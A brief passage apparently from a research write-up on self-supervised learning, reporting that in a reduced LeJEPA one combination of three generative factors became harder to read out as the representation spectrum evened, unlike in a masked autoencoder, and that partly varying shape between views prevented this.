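Nearly every decline affected the same combination of the three factors, while the other combinations stayed readable. So a network can make one of its learned directions harder to read while its spectrum becomes more even. The evidence comes from one image generator and a reduced version of LeJEPA. A masked autoencoder trained on the same images showed no such decline. Letting the shape differ partly between the two views prevented the decline in all ten runs, but turning off weight decay did not.
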